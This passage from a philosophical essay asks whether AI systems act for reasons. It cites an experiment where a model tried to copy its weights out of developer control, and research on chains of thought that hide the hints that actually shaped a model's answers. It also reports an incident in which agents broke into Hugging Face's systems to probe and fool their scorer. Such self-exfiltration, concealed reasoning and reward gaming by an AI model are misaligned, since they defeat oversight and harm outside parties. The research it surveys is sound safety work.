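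But his standard for reasons-responsiveness is too low. He would have counted unchanging decisions as evidence against his hypothesis, but a decision can change without responding to a reason. For example, the fact that the person in danger is your daughter may be a reason to save her first, but your colleagues' laughter is usually a poor reason to act differently. We have to decide in advance which changes in the situation ought to affect the decision, and in which direction.

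*Against Coercion* cites an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Opus an opportunity to copy its weights out of its developer's control. In one setting, the model tried 35–80% of the time when it had information about a new training objective, and only 0.5% of the time when it didn't. We would expect this pattern if the model were responding to a reason, since a system that wanted to keep its values would have a reason to copy itself only if something threatened them.

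But stories about an AI that learns of a threat and finds an escape route are familiar, and a model might continue one without wanting to protect anything. We could use Ward's test to check this, by telling the model about the new objective but also guaranteeing that its values would survive even if it stayed where it was. If it still tried to copy itself, it wasn't doing so to protect its values.

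We can also vary how much an agent must give up to do the right thing. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) did this with game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, on the idea that someone who helps for a moral reason should be less easily put off by having to give up more. But an agent might keep helping simply because it is inflexible, so experimenters also need to increase what it must give up for something with no moral significance. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about the agents' moral thinking, and it expresses doubt that they would act differently if the one they were helping weren't there.

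Most tests of moral judgement aren't designed to show whether considerations guide a model's answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the considerations that matter. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that the *Nature* team thinks current tests don't prove competence.

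In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that tests rely too heavily on prepackaged scenarios. Someone who writes a short dilemma has usually decided which facts are relevant and left out the rest. A model could do well on such dilemmas and still overlook a visa rule on page 40 of a travel file.

### Building reasons into a system

An engineer could design a system to respond to reasons instead of hoping that it learns to do so in training. Baum and colleagues' *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a reinforcement learning agent with a filter that removes impermissible actions before the agent chooses. The filter uses the philosopher John Horty's formal account of reasons, in which each reason is the "if" part of a rule that favours a type of action, and some rules have priority over others.

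In the flight case, one rule might be that the agent should avoid a flight if the traveller lacks a visa it requires, and another that the agent should book the earliest flight if she is in a hurry. These rules conflict if the earliest flight requires a visa she lacks. If the visa rule has priority, the filter removes that flight, and the agent chooses among the others as it was trained to, perhaps by price.

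Baum and colleagues also want the agent to learn its rules. A moral judge would give it feedback on its actions, and the agent would revise its rules until they justified what it did. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops a similar design, in which the agent recognises morally relevant facts, uses a theory it has learnt to infer its obligations from them, and is then bound by those obligations.

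This system has an advantage over an ordinary language model because we can read its rules and see which one ruled out a flight. That makes it easier to tell whether the agent avoided the flight because of the visa or the airline. But the system relies on accurate labels for the facts. If nothing labels the traveller as lacking a visa, the visa rule never applies, and much of the skill in responding to reasons is noticing such facts. A ranking of rules is also a crude substitute for weighing reasons. Several minor drawbacks can together outweigh a major one, but the ranking doesn't account for this unless someone adds a rule for the combination.

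It is also unclear whose reasons these are. If the trained part of the system selects flights only by price and the filter stops it from booking unsuitable ones, we might compare the system to a greedy travel agent with a conscientious supervisor. Being able to learn from a judge makes the system more like Robert, who changed his behaviour after his spouse pointed out that his reason for avoiding the doctor was a bad one. But Robert could then see for himself that the reason was bad, whereas this agent would adopt whatever rules the judge's feedback favoured.

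### How much responsiveness is enough?

*Against Coercion* argues that weak responsiveness is enough, and that present language models arguably have some. The paper takes this grade of responsiveness from Fischer and Ravizza and describes it fairly, but Fischer and Ravizza think moral responsibility requires *moderate* responsiveness. Weak responsiveness is a very low standard for the "free intentional action" that *Against Coercion* expects of future systems, since even the erratic booking agent, which noticed only one problem in ten, meets it.

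However, the paper's evidence suggests that present models do more than the bare minimum. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. A model that has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel can't be both completely honest and as encouraging as the friend would like, so it has to find a compromise without a fixed rule. The paper argues that the model can't do this without tracking the user's reasons, which raises the question of why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

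A language model might track other people's reasons without having any of its own. A detective who has no reason to use a back door can still work out that a burglar has one. Tracking others' reasons shows that a system has some of the skill that responding to reasons requires. On a desire-based account, though, a system without ends would still have no reasons of its own.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a more demanding condition. He argues that we can hold a system accountable only if it has *commitments*. A system is committed to a goal if, when its limits change, it still pursues the goal as well as those limits allow, changing its strategy if necessary. Suppose a chess program uses the best rule of thumb for looking five moves ahead. If it keeps that rule when it becomes able to look fifty moves ahead and a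 better rule is available, it isn't committed to winning in this sense.

Commitment comes in degrees. One vegan might eat meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is on the menu, while another would eat it only if he were starving on a desert island. Fleig-Goldstein counts one system as more committed than another if every condition that makes it give in would also make the other give in, but not the reverse. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment, neither is more committed.

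Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have limited commitments. If you told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 stood by its answer. But when users asked some image generators for a room with no elephant, the generators produced a room with an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then produced another image with an elephant. He says newer models handle this request better but have similar problems elsewhere.

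GPT-4's arithmetic also shows why we can't follow Porter in counting every change of answer as responsiveness to reasons. A user's insistence is only sometimes evidence that he knows something, so a model that always gives in to it is no more responsive to reasons than one that never does.

Fleig-Goldstein's condition seems too strong for merely having reasons. Frank avoided the doctor for a reason, even though he could not stop after admitting that the reason was a bad one. The condition may also be too weak, because the experimenter chooses the goal and the system needn't want to achieve it. Some ordinary software sorts short lists by one method and long lists by another, and switches again when memory is scarce. By Fleig-Goldstein's test, this software has at least a narrow commitment to sorting lists. He could reply that the commitment is too limited to matter, but we would still hesitate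 to say that the software had any reason to sort them.

His test would be to see what the flight-booking agent does when the online database it normally uses to check visa rules is down. If it looks for the rules on an embassy's website, or tells the traveller that it couldn't check, it is still pursuing the goal of a trip that works. If it keeps querying the database and then books the cheapest flight anyway, its apparent concern with visas was only a habit of consulting one source.

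## Whether the reasons a model states are the ones it acts on

The easiest way to find out why a booking agent avoided a flight would be to read its chain of thought. Suppose it wrote that the traveller would be turned away without a visa, then booked the direct flight. That looks like a statement of its reason, but the text could be related to the booking in at least three ways:

- *It produces the booking.* The sentence about visas becomes part of the model's input and can affect everything that comes after it. Without that sentence, the agent would have booked the cheapest flight.
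- *It accompanies a choice already made.* Processing inside the model settles on the direct flight before the text gets to visas, and the agent would have booked that flight whatever it wrote.
- *It produces part of the booking.* The sentence about visas rules out the cheapest flight, but an aversion that the text never mentions decides between the two flights that are left.

The text could be identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers plant a cue and see whether the model mentions it, edit or cut the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or inspect the model's internal activity.

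### Planting a cue

A model's internal process may be too complicated for anyone to work out, which makes it hard to check the model's stated reasons against it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a way around this. The experimenter adds something to the question that changes the model's answer, so at least one influence on the answer is known.

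An early finding comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers gave models cues, such as attributing an answer to an authority or providing worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a similar test on *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in text before they answer. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.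 *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model used a hint while writing that it saw none in the question.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Models acknowledged the hint's influence at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size, so we can't say how faithfully language models in general report their reasons.

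These rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is too little to explain the gap between Seed and DeepSeek, but small differences between models may reflect the choice of method.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap may have a more innocent explanation, since an answer usually argues briefly for a conclusion rather than recounting how the writer reached it. The search also counts passages that mention the hint only to dismiss it.

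In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models can give unfaithful reasoning even when asked ordinary questions with no planted cue. Some models had systematic biases that their reasoning didn't mention, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models did better than others but still had both problems.

### An incomplete report can still be true

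Suppose a human travel agent avoids a flight because it requires a transit visa, and she only thought to check because a colleague made a remark about the airport. If she cites the visa and leaves out the remark, her explanation is incomplete, but the visa was still her reason. A planted hint might work the same way, by leading a model to an argument that then produces the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test confuses unfaithful reports with incomplete ones. They told three small models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or gave the answer away in other ways. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested whether these chains of thought had affected the models' answers.

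One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it did so in 60%. So some of the text that failed the cue test contributed to the answer.

Another test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The model first writes its reasoning without the hint, then again with it. The experimenters can mix the two versions of the question with the two versions of the reasoning, and measure the probability *p* that the model gives the hinted answer:

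direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose *p* is 10% with the old reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises *p* to 30%, while supplying the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 50%. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so more of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning.

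With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the text never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was usually larger when hidden labels revealed the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked it.

This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the text states the model's reason. A model that had already settled on the professor's answer might write an argument for it, and the argument would then raise the answer's probability for any reader, including the model itself. Similarly, a lawyer defending a client can talk himself into believing that she is innocent.

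Zaman and Srivastava also let the models answer repeatedly. With the professor's hint, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of sixteen attempts about 90% of the time, but only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor on each attempt would be enough to produce that result. Repeated attempts hardly helped with the other two hints in the small models, which Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence that something more systematic than luck is involved. But sixteen attempts also wouldn't help much if the chance of mentioning those hints was close to zero.

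### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Replacing the reasoning with dots is one of several tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the others: asking for an answer with no reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, and rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the answer follows the inserted mistake, that is strong evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer.

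According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), recent work finds that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This explains much of the variation in results between tasks. Similarly, few people can multiply two four-digit numbers without writing anything down, so what they write is probably how they got the answer. But someone who knows the capital of France can write a paragraph about how she knows it, and cutting the paragraph won't change her answer.

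However, if the answer stays the same when text is removed, that doesn't prove the text had no effect. A sentence about visas might lead a model to make a booking that it would have reached by another route without the sentence, just as the tenant who left because of the fire would have left anyway when her friend phoned. And a model that corrects a mistake inserted into its reasoning will give the same answer as before, even though it used the text.

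### Looking inside the model

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) examines when a model settles on its answer. The experimenters used *probes*, small programs that predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and also interrupted the model to force an early answer. They compared both methods with a monitor that read the chain of thought so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

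On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probes and the forced answers were accurate at the start of the reasoning, while the monitor couldn't identify the answer until later. The paper calls such reasoning *performative*, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. Performative reasoning was much less common on harder questions.

Reasoning that comes after a choice can still be accurate. If you see at a glance that a bridge is out, you turn the car round and then tell your passenger why. Your explanation didn't cause you to turn round, but it correctly states your reason. Likewise, the visa rule could guide a model's processing before the model writes anything about it. To find out whether it did, we need to know what the early processing responded to as well as when it finished.

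*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method for finding internal states that a model can put into words. For each state, the method estimates which words the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. The averaging is meant to pick out states that the model could talk about if the occasion arose.

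In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, a method for reading the model's internal activity as words detected "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of that activity with the rugby component, the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's internal representation of each concept into a part that the method could read as words and a remainder. The readable part typically made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

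So these reports depend on the model's internal states and aren't just plausible remarks about sport. To be reports of the model's *reasons*, they must also draw on the same states that guide its choices. There is some evidence of this. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new internal representations mostly reversed the improvement.

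But another of their experiments shows that something can guide a model without the model being ready to report it. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and it supplied one. The concept *adjective* appeared among the readable states only when they asked for the next word's part of speech. Similarly, a booking agent could respond to the airline's name without "airline" appearing among the things it was ready to say. The method also mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, so it might miss something like "she would need a transit visa".

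### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked why they had chosen a pair, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

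In a choice-blindness experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

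Suppose someone chooses a photograph of a woman without earrings, is handed a photograph of a different woman, and says he chose her for her earrings. The earrings can't have been what attracted him. So people can explain a choice fluently, and perhaps sincerely, without consulting whatever produced it. He may still have had a reason for the original choice, such as the first woman's smile, and lost track of which photograph he was holding.

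### When misreporting is no defence

When Robert said he was too busy to see the doctor, he misreported his reason, but he still had one and acted on it. A defender of language models can say the same about an unfaithful chain of thought. A professor's opinion is usually some evidence that an answer is right, so a model that adopts the professor's answer may be acting for a good reason that it leaves out of its report.

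This reply is right not to require accurate self-reports. If we required them, the three-year-old who fetches her coat because it is snowing might not act for a reason, and neither might many adults. But the reply fails if the influence that the model left out wasn't a consideration for it. People chose the pair of stockings on the right because of its position, but no one treated being on the right as a point in its favour. The shoppers may still have acted for a reason, since they wanted the best pair and this one seemed best to them. If a black square changes a model's answer without affecting anything that the model treats as evidence, the square is only an explanatory reason.

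We can test which kind of influence a hint has. A model that treats the professor's opinion as a reason should give it less weight if we add that she was guessing, or that she studies medieval French and the question is about chemistry. If the model adopts her answer just as often, it is probably responding just to the appearance of an answer in the prompt.

The reply also fails if the report was our only evidence of a reason. Other things we know about Robert, including that he called the doctor after his spouse pointed out his fear, lead us to believe that he acted out of fear. But suppose our only evidence that a booking agent acts for reasons is that it writes sensible paragraphs about visas, and these turn out to have no connection with its bookings. The agent might still have had some other reason, but we would need independent evidence of that, such as how its bookings change when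 the facts do. Text that could not have affected the choice also can't show that the agent deliberated about it.

A different defence draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that stating a reason is more like taking on a commitment, which you must then defend or withdraw, than reporting what moved you. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to Claude Sonnet. The model opposed banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, partly because they offer "genuine comfort". When Muhammad told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these companions worsen people's mental health, it agreed that this conflicted with what it had said, but it never plainly withdrew the claim. Muhammad concludes that it was better at describing how to revise a view than at revising one. This was a single conversation, and many people would also be guarded about studies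 they had only been asked to imagine. But the standard is useful because we can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the model.

### What motivated the agents at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" wanting to understand the program that scored the agents' work, rather than wanting to steal the answers.

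Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and chains of thought. They had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the motives that each expressed. The commonest were these:

| Motive expressed in the agent's text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
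| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

These tags hardly separate the two leading motives, because most of the agents expressed both. When the AI model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart and it had no time to check the tags carefully. METR also found that the AI model tended to favor whichever agent it was reading about.

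The agents' actions are better evidence. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had already found another way to produce the required answer. They kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. If they had only wanted the answer, they would have had little reason to break into anything, which is close to Ward and colleagues' test of intention. Before the attack, most of their joint effort had also gone into finding ways to fool the scoring process. This evidence doesn't exclude the other motive, because an agent whose task was possible might still have wanted a record of a proper solution.

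The agents also wrote openly about cheating, which suggests that their chains of thought weren't just excuses, though they could still have left things out. METR couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. So the investigators couldn't cut passages from its reasoning, or tell it that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer and see whether it still joined in. It may become harder to tell which reasons a model acts on, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

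If the attribution is right, the agents' *motivating* reason was roughly that Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. It doesn't follow that this was a normative reason to break in. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI hadn't set it up to check how they got their answers. If they had beliefs at all, they were in this respect like Bernie, who reached for a gin and tonic that wasn't there.

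The motive also doesn't explain why the agents were disposed to act on it. The impossible tasks are part of that explanation, and the agents' training may be another part, but METR's investigation didn't cover training. The attack had no single motive, since roughly 700 agents took part. For a quarter of the agents sampled, one motive was an assignment from another agent, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking in would help them.

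Some of the agents did recognise a reason against the attack. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and others were doing the same. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it seems to have been receptive to that reason without reacting to it. In another case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents whether they objected. One replied that this would be manipulating a real person, and the agent dropped the idea. The objection seems to have made a difference, but it isn't clear whether the agent held back because sending the email would have been wrong or because another agent had told it not to.
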